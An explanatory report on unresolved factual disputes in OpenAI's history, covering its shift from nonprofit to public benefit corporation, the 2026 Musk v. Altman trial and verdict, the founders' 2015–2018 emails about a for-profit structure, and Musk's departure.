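# Unresolved factual disputes in OpenAI's history

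## OpenAI's leaders, its structure and the evidence about its past

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By May 2026, it was a business worth $852 billion and heading for a stock-market listing, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). People who took part in that change give incompatible accounts of who first proposed a for-profit company, why Elon Musk left in 2018, what the directors knew of ChatGPT before its launch, why they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and what OpenAI's leaders knew about contract terms that let the company take back former employees' equity. Some of them have testified under oath, and Musk's lawsuit has made many of their private messages public. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 on a ground that left the underlying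 history undecided.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's suit in federal court in Oakland, California, set out the undisputed part of this history in an order of 15 January 2026. FindLaw publishes the order as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*. The founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work. They chose a nonprofit that would not serve anyone's private gain. By 2017 they doubted donations could ever pay for the work, and they argued over restructuring in emails that both sides now cite.

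On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. It was a "capped-profit" company, in which employees and investors could earn a return up to a limit and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A witness testifying on OpenAI's behalf put the limit "north of $250 billion". OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with rights to as much as $20 billion in profits, and it followed with $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

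The nonprofit's directors, usually called "the board", therefore had the power to dismiss the chief executive of a company in which investors had billions at stake. They dismissed Altman in November 2023. He was back within days, but investors were alarmed, and Fortune (2025) reported that they told him they did not want the nonprofit's directors to put their money at risk again. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a "b-corp" in the founders' notes of 2017), which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, and Microsoft took about 27%. Witnesses for OpenAI testified that the foundation still governs the new company, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*.

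| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit |
| 20 February 2018 | Musk resigns from the board |
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI announces its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | The board fires Altman, who returns within days |
| October 2025 | The for-profit arm becomes a public benefit corporation |
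| April and May 2026 | Musk v. Altman goes to trial in Oakland |

### The people

Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and earlier ran Y Combinator, which invests in young startups. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Altman at the start, gave it about $38 million, and in 2023 co-founded a competitor, xAI. Greg Brockman, another founder, is OpenAI's president, and his private notes became evidence in the lawsuit. Ilya Sutskever, also a founder, was chief scientist until 2024 and was on the board that fired Altman. Shivon Zilis served as an OpenAI director, worked for Musk, and has children with him.

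The board had six members when it fired Altman. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and the other three came from outside the company. Helen Toner researched AI policy at Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, then became chairman.

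Four more people in this report come from OpenAI's staff. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran the company for a few days after the firing. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer and former general counsel, matters mainly to the dispute over equity. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Jan Leike and Sutskever led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the month Leike resigned.

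### What each kind of evidence can prove

Emails, messages, notes and contracts from the time of the events are usually the best evidence, because most of their writers did not know what the later dispute would be about. But a single document can prove very little. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, read of Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. The email shows that Scott had thought of the question, but not what the donors knew. Notes from the time can also be cryptic. A record of a Microsoft meeting in October 2020 contains the phrase "we are effectively owning" with no object, and Gonzalez Rogers, in the order on FindLaw, added that the object was "presumably" OpenAI. A private note such as Brockman's can show what its writer wanted on a given day, but not that anyone else agreed.

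Sworn testimony has two safeguards, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers may cross-examine. Some of the testimony was given in court and some in depositions, which are sworn questioning before the trial. It still relies on memories of events up to ten years old, and most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is worth close to $30 billion, and Sutskever put his own at about $7 billion, the Miami Herald reported. Altman has no direct stake but holds interests in companies that do business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion. Musk owns a competitor. These interests don't make an account false, but they are a reason to look for support from someone who doesn't share them.

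Testimony carries the most weight when it hurts the witness's own case. Musk said in his deposition that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", which strongly supported OpenAI's defence that he had sued too late.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End* (2026), the trial depended more on credibility than on documents. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that the defendants could not win unless it believed Altman. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that every document corroborated Altman and none corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Corroboration is a better test than character, because a general reputation for honesty or dishonesty cannot show what someone said in a particular meeting. But Eddy was arguing for her client, and Gonzalez Rogers had already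 found in January that some of the documents, including Brockman's notes, could support Musk's version.

A public statement proves that a company said something on a certain date and that outsiders could have known it from then on. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm on 11 March 2019, so anyone could have learned of it after that date. But the announcement is poor evidence about whatever it left out. Musk argued that OpenAI's disclosures were "bare bones" and hid how much had moved out of the nonprofit.

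Anonymous reports are harder to assess because readers, unlike the journalist, do not know who the source is or how close that person was to the events. Readers also cannot tell whether three anonymous accounts come from three people or one. These reports are most useful when they describe a document or meeting in enough detail for someone to confirm or deny it later.

Companies and litigants also choose which of their documents to publish. Genuine documents can still mislead, because readers cannot see the replies and drafts that were left out. OpenAI has released batches of founders' emails that favour its version of events, and Fortune described emails Musk brought to court that seemed to show him objecting to any departure from the nonprofit. A lawsuit partly corrects for this selection through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. Brockman's notes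 emerged that way. But the public record still has gaps. In January Gonzalez Rogers allowed the parties to keep some material sealed, though she reserved the right to reconsider anything they used at trial.

Several of the disputes depend on what a person knew, which a signature alone does not prove. Suppose a shop manager signs a thirty-page lease, and a clause on page 27 lets the landlord double the rent. A court may well hold her to the higher rent because she signed, but her signature does not prove that she knew about the clause. An email in which she asked about the clause would prove that she knew, and a budget in which she had set aside money for the increase would prove it less directly.

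Courts also distinguish between suspicion and knowledge. Musk accused Microsoft of knowingly helping OpenAI break its duties. In the order on FindLaw, Gonzalez Rogers explained that he had to show actual knowledge, not just a vague suspicion of wrongdoing, though he could do so by inference from circumstances. She held that Scott's email, the 2020 meeting notes and a 2022 plan to remove the nonprofit "from formal control" were enough to send the question to trial, which is well short of finding that Microsoft knew. The law also has a weaker standard, based on what a person should have discovered from the information available. The outcome of the 2026 trial depended on what Musk should have discovered under that standard.

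### Musk v. Altman: the trial and the verdict

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. He said that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a nonprofit, open-source laboratory and then turned it into a business for their own gain. OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this. In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide the case without a trial. A judge considering that step must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing it, so her refusal meant only that important facts were in dispute.

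Fortune (2026) reported that the case against OpenAI had narrowed to two claims by the time the trial opened. One was breach of charitable trust, which is the misuse of money given for a particular charitable purpose. The other was unjust enrichment, which is keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also went to the jury. Musk wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, Altman removed from the board and the restructuring reversed.

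The nine jurors' verdict was advisory, so the decision was left to Gonzalez Rogers, who would also have settled any remedies in a second stage. The verdict form had eight questions, starting with those on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). If the jury found against Musk on the deadline, it would not need to answer the rest.

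Each claim had its own cut-off date, which The American Bazaar gave as 5 August 2021 for the first, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third. The first two dates are three years and two years before Musk filed his suit. The limitation period starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it, so both sides had to argue about what Musk knew and when. Before the trial, OpenAI's lawyers had pointed to his suspicions in 2017, a term sheet for OpenAI LP that Altman sent him in August 2018, and Microsoft's public announcement of its investment in July 2019. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he could not have seen the full extent of the change until the $10 billion Microsoft deal of 2023.

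On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

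*Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (The Decoder, 2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts came with conditions, whether Altman and Brockman misled him, or whether either man enriched himself unjustly. The verdict also does not establish that Musk knew of the alleged wrong before the cut-off dates, since it was enough that he should have known.

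Both sides nonetheless claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, but the jury was not asked about Musk's motives. In a post on X quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk correctly wrote that the judge and jury "never actually ruled on the merits". He went on to write that Altman and Brockman had beyond question enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", which the verdict doesn't support either.

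In the same post Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing, but its article reports only the announcement. His lawyers were still preparing the appeal on 26 May, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). These reports establish that he intended to appeal, but the docket, the court's register of filings, would show whether he did and whether an appeal is now pending. A notice of appeal from July 2026 belongs to a different case, xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

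An appeal would face a practical obstacle because the date by which Musk should have known is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The advisory jury adds uncertainty. The law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law that its verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026), so an appeal would have to challenge the judge's own adoption of the finding. Even if Musk won on the deadline, that would not by itself establish that OpenAI had broken a promise.

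The verdict also did not resolve Musk's antitrust claims, which Gonzalez Rogers had set aside for a later phase of the same suit. They concern competition between AI companies and would not require a ruling on what the founders promised one another. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers after the verdict that she was not sure these were "actually good claims".

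## Who first proposed a for-profit structure

Musk told the court that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business. OpenAI usually answers that Musk wanted a business too. To support this, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages from 2015 to 2022 in a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

The two sides are often arguing about different plans, because the founders discussed four of them between 2015 and 2018. In November 2015, before OpenAI existed, they considered a company alongside the nonprofit. In July 2017 they talked about changing the existing nonprofit. In September 2017 they negotiated over a public benefit corporation, and in 2018 OpenAI's leaders designed the capped-profit company that they announced in 2019. The documents suggest that different people proposed each plan, so evidence about who proposed one can mislead when used to explain another.

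### A company alongside the nonprofit, 2015

Altman's first known pitch to Musk, an email of 25 May 2015, was for a nonprofit. He wanted the technology to belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the people working on it would get "startup-like compensation if it works". That phrase describes staff pay, and Altman did not suggest setting up a company. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises a June email in which he explained the pay in more detail. A foundation would own the technology, and researchers would receive salaries plus shares in Y Combinator, so that their financial gain would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

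On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk that the laboratory would be a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. Musk replied that the structure did not seem optimal and added, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company, which can issue shares and pay profits to shareholders. No earlier published document shows any of the founders suggesting a for-profit entity.

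The reason Musk gave was that paying people a nonprofit salary together with Y Combinator stock "muddies the alignment of incentives". An ordinary company could have solved that problem by paying staff in its own shares. Musk did not say who would own the company, whether the nonprofit would control it, or which of the two would do the research. When OpenAI quotes the email in its commentary, it replaces the sentence about incentives with an ellipsis, although the full email appears below.

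He also seems to have dropped the idea within days. In another email that month he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity, and wrote that any surplus revenue would go into its reserves. The Verge dates this email only to November 2015. But Musk suggested the name "Freemind" in it, and the founders discussed that name between 22 and 24 November, so he probably wrote it shortly after the C-corp email. On 22 November he proposed another solution to the pay problem, a cash bonus that staff could convert into Y Combinator stock or possibly SpaceX stock. OpenAI's post leaves out the charity email. On 8 December the founders filed the nonprofit's articles of incorporation.

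Based on the published documents, Musk was the first to suggest a for-profit entity. He did so in one sentence of an email written before the laboratory existed, and he then supported the nonprofit. The email would contradict a claim that he had never considered a for-profit, but it is not evidence that he proposed converting OpenAI.

### Changing the existing nonprofit, 2016 and 2017

A nonprofit can earn revenue, so early talk of revenue does not show who first proposed a for-profit structure. In May 2016, for example, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI might "even generate revenue ourselves one day", but he was not suggesting a change of structure.

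The first known doubt about the nonprofit structure came from Musk. In December 2016 he wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was moving very fast and that OpenAI might not catch up. He added that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because its sense of urgency was lower. However, he was writing to people at another company and did not propose a replacement.

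By the summer of 2017 the founders had a more practical reason to reconsider. OpenAI was training a system to play the video game Dota 2 and needed far more compute than expected. On 12 July Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a plan to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used for training, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated up to $12 million for equipment and another $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. He thought AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2017 was about $33 million, nearly all of it from donations and grants.

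Sutskever's email also raised the possibility of exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. He wrote, "We have a structural idea for how to do this", and suggested discussing it on a call. He probably meant a merger, since on the same day Brockman and Zilis, who was acting as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, exchanged messages about a "reverse merger". In a reverse merger, one company formally buys another, but the acquired company's owners end up in control. No published document explains how this would have worked with a nonprofit. But Cerebras was a business, so any merger with it would have forced the founders to think about OpenAI's legal form.

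Brockman met Musk on 13 July and wrote to Zilis that evening. He said they had discussed the merger "a bit" before the conversation "turned into talking about structure", independently of Cerebras. According to Brockman, Musk said a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman added that he and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons".

Brockman's message is good evidence that all three men were open to a change by that date. He wrote it within hours, long before any lawsuit, and sent it to someone who worked closely with Musk and could have checked it with him. It is weaker evidence about who started the discussion, because Brockman did not record who raised the subject. He and Sutskever may have arrived with reasons already worked out. Brockman also reported that Musk was about to ask someone for a donation, so Musk had not given up on charitable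 funding.

On 21 July, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about China's plans for AI and commented, "Maybe another reason to change course." Brockman replied that he agreed completely and proposed that OpenAI stay a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become an "AI research + hardware for-profit" in 2018, and later turn into a government project. Musk answered that he had a "tentative game plan" to discuss at the weekend. His word "another" suggests that the two had already talked about changing course, but he did not write what the new course should be. Brockman's reply is the earliest published email that proposes a for-profit OpenAI with a starting date.

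Musk then pushed the work forward. On 11 August, after OpenAI's system beat top players at one-on-one Dota 2, he told the others it was "Time to make the next step for OpenAI" and called the win the "triggering event". That month Zilis was already corresponding with Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, about registering a for-profit branch.

Musk was therefore the first founder known to have questioned the nonprofit in writing, and Brockman was the first known to have proposed a for-profit successor. OpenAI says that "We and Elon agreed" on the change in the summer of 2017. These documents support that description, and not an account in which Musk forced the idea on the others or they forced it on him. It is still unknown who first raised the idea aloud. An agenda for the 13 July meeting, or notes by someone other than Brockman, might settle this.

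### The public benefit corporation, September 2017

The best evidence on this plan is a set of notes from a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk wanted to know how to move from a nonprofit to something that was both an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" and a "B-corp or C-corp or something". Later in the call he said he had "never even heard of a B-corp until sam brought it up".

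Altman apparently introduced Musk to the idea. Musk had no obvious reason in 2017 to give Altman undeserved credit, and he made the remark in passing. But the notes are not a transcript, and Musk's words don't make clear whether Altman had recommended a public benefit corporation for OpenAI or only mentioned that such companies exist. A message from Altman in August or early September 2017 could show which he did.

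Sutskever argued for a new company "beholden to the mission". He found it less appealing to keep the nonprofit and add a C corp, because the C corp would not be "beholden". Musk agreed that a new company sounded better. He said they would not shut down the nonprofit, which should "still exist in some form", and promised to look into the details the next day.

Both sides have since misdescribed this call. Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but they left out the first half of his sentence, in which he asked how to move away from a nonprofit.

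OpenAI also claims more in its commentary than the notes show. It says that Sutskever, not Musk, suggested connecting the for-profit to the mission, although Musk had spoken of a philanthropic endeavour before Sutskever said anything on the subject. It also says that Musk agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today". OpenAI describes that structure as one in which the nonprofit controls the company, but nobody in the published notes proposes that the nonprofit should control the new company or own any of it.

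After the call, Musk acted on his promise, writing to Zilis and others that month, "We should get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp". He added that he had still heard nothing from Altman. OpenAI says he directed Birchall to set up the company, which was incorporated on 15 September 2017. OpenAI gives its name as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., but The Verge, listing the certificate of incorporation, calls it OpenAI, Inc. The founders had not yet agreed who would own or run it, and no published document suggests OpenAI ever moved staff or technology into it.

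Altman seems to have brought up the public benefit corporation, Sutskever argued for it, and Musk had one registered. OpenAI is right that Musk "created" that corporation, but this doesn't mean the idea was his.

### The equity and control Musk sought

The founders found it much harder to agree on who would own and control the company. On 28 August 2017 Zilis sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever were still trying to answer. By her account, they could accept Musk having nearly full control at first if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. But they wanted an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI, and that power would be spread more widely after two or three years. They also wanted to raise $200 million to $1 billion at the start. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a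 company.

On 4 September Zilis and Brockman exchanged messages about Musk's terms. One message, which OpenAI attributes to Zilis, described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of between 50% and 60%. That month Birchall emailed Musk a table of proposed shareholdings. According to The Verge, it gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. That left 15.77% for employees and anyone else.

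Birchall described the table as a clearer version of one that "Ilya and Greg are proposing". This complicates OpenAI's statement that Musk "demanded majority equity" but does not disprove it. Brockman and Sutskever may have offered him 51% because he had already insisted on a majority. In another exchange that September, they sent Musk a shareholding table for his approval, and he told them they were "pushing too hard here". The Verge does not give the percentages in that table or the order of the two emails. The dated drafts would show who first proposed a majority for Musk and what he objected to.

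The arguments over the board were more directly about control. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman, which would have allowed a three-to-three tie. In an email of 13 September, Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably to 16, when his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called his "min comfort level".

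Musk would have lost his majority if the board had grown from seven seats to twelve as he expected, because his four seats would have fallen from 57% of the board to 33%. But he also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Two of his four appointees could therefore have blocked every new director and preserved his majority. In the letter of 20 September that ended these talks, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI".

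At trial Musk defended the terms as temporary. According to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, he said he had wanted a majority to make sure that the company "would go in the right direction" and because he was providing most of the money. He expected his percentage to fall as the company issued shares to others. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes the plan as four seats for Musk on a board of 12. Twelve was the size he hoped the board would reach, so this description makes his opening position look weaker than it was.

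Musk also testified that he and Altman might have been co-chairs, but that he did not recall any discussion of who would be chief executive. The letter of 20 September is better evidence, because Brockman and Sutskever wrote it to Musk himself while the negotiations were still fresh. They reminded him that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge. In the same letter they asked Altman why the title was so important to him, so Musk was apparently not the only one who wanted it.

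To explain why his terms were rejected, Musk told the jury that Altman had supported them at first but then, as Musk understood it, turned Brockman and Sutskever against them. The letter supports part of this. In it, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control while "Sam stood his ground". This shows that Altman resisted, but not that he had changed his mind or persuaded the other two to change theirs.

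OpenAI makes two more claims about the negotiations but has published no document from 2017 to support either. It says Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In its 2024 post, OpenAI added that Musk had said he did not care about equity personally, while in 2026 it wrote that he said he "needed and deserved" a majority. OpenAI also says Musk talked about his children controlling AGI when the founders discussed succession. Both claims may be accurate, but they are recollections by one side in a lawsuit and are weaker evidence than the percentages and board seats.

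### The capped-profit company, 2018

After the public benefit corporation was abandoned, OpenAI's leaders looked for another way to raise money. In January 2018 they were considering an initial coin offering (ICO), a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January, and that the ICO was meant to raise $10 billion and would have involved a for-profit subsidiary.

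The emails confirm only part of this. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of OpenAI's safety staff had concerns about the ICO, and said he wanted to consult the whole team. Musk replied "Absolutely", so he evidently knew about the plan and had not yet rejected it. Ten days later he rejected it, writing that OpenAI and everyone involved would lose credibility. None of the published emails mentions a for-profit subsidiary in connection with the ICO, so OpenAI's account is the only source for that detail. The plan itself, or legal advice about it, would show whether OpenAI intended to create one.

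Brockman answered Musk on the evening of 31 January. He wrote that Altman was designing a way to raise money without a public offering, and that they would like to hear Musk's opinion of it. This may be the first trace of the capped-profit company, but Brockman mentioned neither a cap nor a for-profit. In the same email he wrote that OpenAI should "Try our best to remain a non-profit". On 11 February, Zilis told Musk that the leaders had still not decided whether to rely on donations, raise equity or sell tokens privately, according to PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

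The cap first appears in an email that Zilis sent Musk on 25 March 2018. She reported that OpenAI had given up the ICO and that Altman was "thinking through an instrument" that would let four or five large companies invest "with a return capped at 50x". On 23 April she described the plan as equity with a fixed maximum return, inside a "rather unique subsidiary structure" that Altman wanted to explain to Musk. By the time OpenAI announced the company in March 2019, the cap for the first investors had doubled to 100 times their investment.

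Altman emailed Musk the terms on 31 August 2018. The Verge lists both the email and the attached term sheet, which establishes the year. The term sheet, which came up repeatedly at the trial, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and put OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The nonprofit's directors would owe legal duties only to the nonprofit. Altman added that he did not expect to take any equity.

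When Zilis forwarded him the email, Birchall called it a "Pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and doubted that it matched OpenAI's claim to be working for humanity and not for money. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, Musk told the court, "I didn't read the whole document", which was apparently four pages long.

This evidence suggests that Altman was the main designer of the capped-profit company. Brockman named him in January, Zilis named him in March, and he sent out the terms in August. However, Zilis was largely passing on what Altman had told her. A lawyer, an investor or a colleague may have thought of the cap, and early drafts of the term sheet would show whether one of them did. No published document indicates that Musk helped design the company.

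### Differences between OpenAI's copies and the court's

Some of the emails that OpenAI published in 2024 differ slightly from the copies in the court record. In OpenAI's version of the letter of 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever say they had been considering their final commitment "(even the non-solicit agreement)". The court's copy has "given the non-solicit agreement" instead. A non-solicit agreement is a promise not to recruit someone else's staff. The difference affects how the agreement related to the commitment, but not the evidence about who had proposed a for-profit.

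The times of the replies differ too. In OpenAI's version, Musk's two answers and Altman's message that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit are all timestamped 2:17 p.m. on 20 September. In the court's copies, Musk wrote at 2:17 p.m. and again at 3:08 p.m., and Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning. Altman therefore had a night to consider his answer, though it looks immediate in OpenAI's version. OpenAI's commentary also dates Musk's email about board seats to 12 September, but he sent it at 12:40 a.m. on the 13th.

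A larger discrepancy concerns the announcement of the capped-profit company. OpenAI says that it sent Musk an advance copy and that his "only feedback" was to ask it to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. The court's copies of the emails show that Altman sent the draft on 6 March 2019. Musk made his request on 11 March, in a message sharing a Bloomberg story about the new company. He seems to have been reacting to the news coverage, so his request is poor evidence that he had studied and accepted the draft.

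### Musk's account of what he would accept

At trial, Musk distinguished between a for-profit that serves a nonprofit and one that replaces it. He repeatedly said he was fine with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm. The Verge's *We're still talking about whether Musk read the term sheet* reports that he acknowledged that he did not object at first when OpenAI proposed one. His lawyers had already told the court that he insisted in 2017 that any new entity support the nonprofit's mission.

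Several documents fit this account. In 2015 Musk suggested a company with a "parallel nonprofit", and on the September 2017 call he wanted to keep the nonprofit in some form. When the talks broke down, he told the others either to do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit.

The terms Musk was negotiating in September 2017 fit it much less well. In Birchall's table, the nonprofit could have owned at most 15.77% of the company, even if employees had received no shares. Musk would have owned more than half and appointed most of the first directors. The published terms did not limit his return or give the nonprofit a board seat. Musk could fairly reply that the founders never completed the deal, and that a public benefit corporation would have had a public purpose in its charter. Still, he was prepared at the time to accept something much larger than a capped arm under a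 nonprofit's control.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that in 2017 Musk wanted to turn OpenAI into "a for-profit company that he could control" and that the other founders refused, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The emails about equity and board seats strongly support her account of what Musk wanted. But Brockman had proposed a for-profit in writing before any terms on equity or board seats appeared, and OpenAI acknowledges that it "came close to accepting" those terms. By mid-September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted, but they disagreed about who would control it.

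## Why Elon Musk left in 2018 and what he had been told

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, five months after the founders' talks about a for-profit company collapsed. OpenAI gave one reason at the time and others after he sued, while Musk says he had stopped trusting his co-founders. He also accuses Altman and Brockman of deceiving him about their plans. That is a separate question, because they could have misled him even if he left for other reasons.

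### The competing explanations

OpenAI publicly explained Musk's departure on 20 February 2018 in "OpenAI supporters", a short notice welcoming new donors. OpenAI (2018) said Musk would leave the board but "continue to donate and advise the organization". It said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove "a potential future conflict", but it didn't mention any disagreement.

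After Musk first sued OpenAI, in early 2024, the company wrote that he had wanted either full control or a merger with Tesla. In December 2024 it attributed his departure to control alone, writing, "When he didn't get majority equity and full control, he walked away". But in January 2026 it wrote that Musk had decided by February 2018 that OpenAI could never raise enough money, and had chosen to build AGI at Tesla instead.

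Musk told the jury that the "final straw" came when his co-founders raised concerns about terms he thought they had accepted. "They had gone back on what they had agreed on previously," he said, according to Bloomberg Government. He concluded that they wanted a for-profit in which they would own as much as possible. The disputed terms would have given Musk a majority of the shares, so in this part of his testimony he was describing a broken business deal more than the betrayal of a charity.

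### The break in September 2017

Brockman and Sutskever sent their letter to Musk and Altman at 2:08 p.m. on 20 September. They objected to the control Musk would have, and admitted that they "did not speak our full truth during the negotiation" because they had been afraid of losing both men as partners. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. They asked all four founders to meet that day and still wrote of "the company that we'll create". They did not propose going back to the nonprofit.

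Musk answered nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would not fund OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. He did not ask them to promise that OpenAI would never have a for-profit arm, although the choice he gave them implied that it would stay a nonprofit for the time being.

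Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure" and knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. Musk replied, "Ok". That evening she reported that Altman was "Great with keeping non-profit", though he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever and wanted ten days away to think. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations, while the other two believed they could raise hundreds of millions.

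Musk later based his fraud claim on these messages. Altman had described his own enthusiasm, and Zilis had passed on what two other people wanted, so neither message was a promise. The guarantee she mentioned had not yet been given. OpenAI says that in early October she told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to give him two more board seats, commit to not quitting for some time, and agree not to recruit OpenAI's staff. It says they never accepted.

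Zilis largely confirmed this at trial. She acknowledged that the two men never agreed to stay for two years or to refrain from recruiting staff after leaving (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Her testimony carries weight here because it hurt Musk, to whom she was close.

### Tesla and the email of 31 January 2018

OpenAI says that a few weeks later Musk began arguing that it should merge into Tesla. Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017 support this. They record Altman and Sutskever discussing how far OpenAI could depend on Tesla, and Brockman's own view that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

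By then Musk's companies were already competing with OpenAI for staff. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and then hired a researcher on the team, Andrej Karpathy. At trial OpenAI's lawyer also showed an email in which Musk told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with Neuralink approaching OpenAI's people. Musk told the jury that people should be free to work where they want. The conflict of interest therefore already existed in February 2018 and was not merely a "potential future" one.

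On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk figures showing that Google dominated the papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Within an hour Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two remedies, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both. He said expanding OpenAI would require far more donations and more credible directors. If they could not fix things, he wrote, he would reduce his involvement to "near zero" and publicly distance himself.

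Karpathy wrote to Musk again shortly before midnight. He thought OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach Google's scale with its existing funding. Becoming a for-profit might attract investors, but building a product would distract OpenAI from research. He wrote that the most promising option was for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". A working self-driving system would help Tesla sell more cars, and the revenue would pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the message to Brockman and Sutskever at 3:52 a.m. with the comment "Andrej is exactly right".

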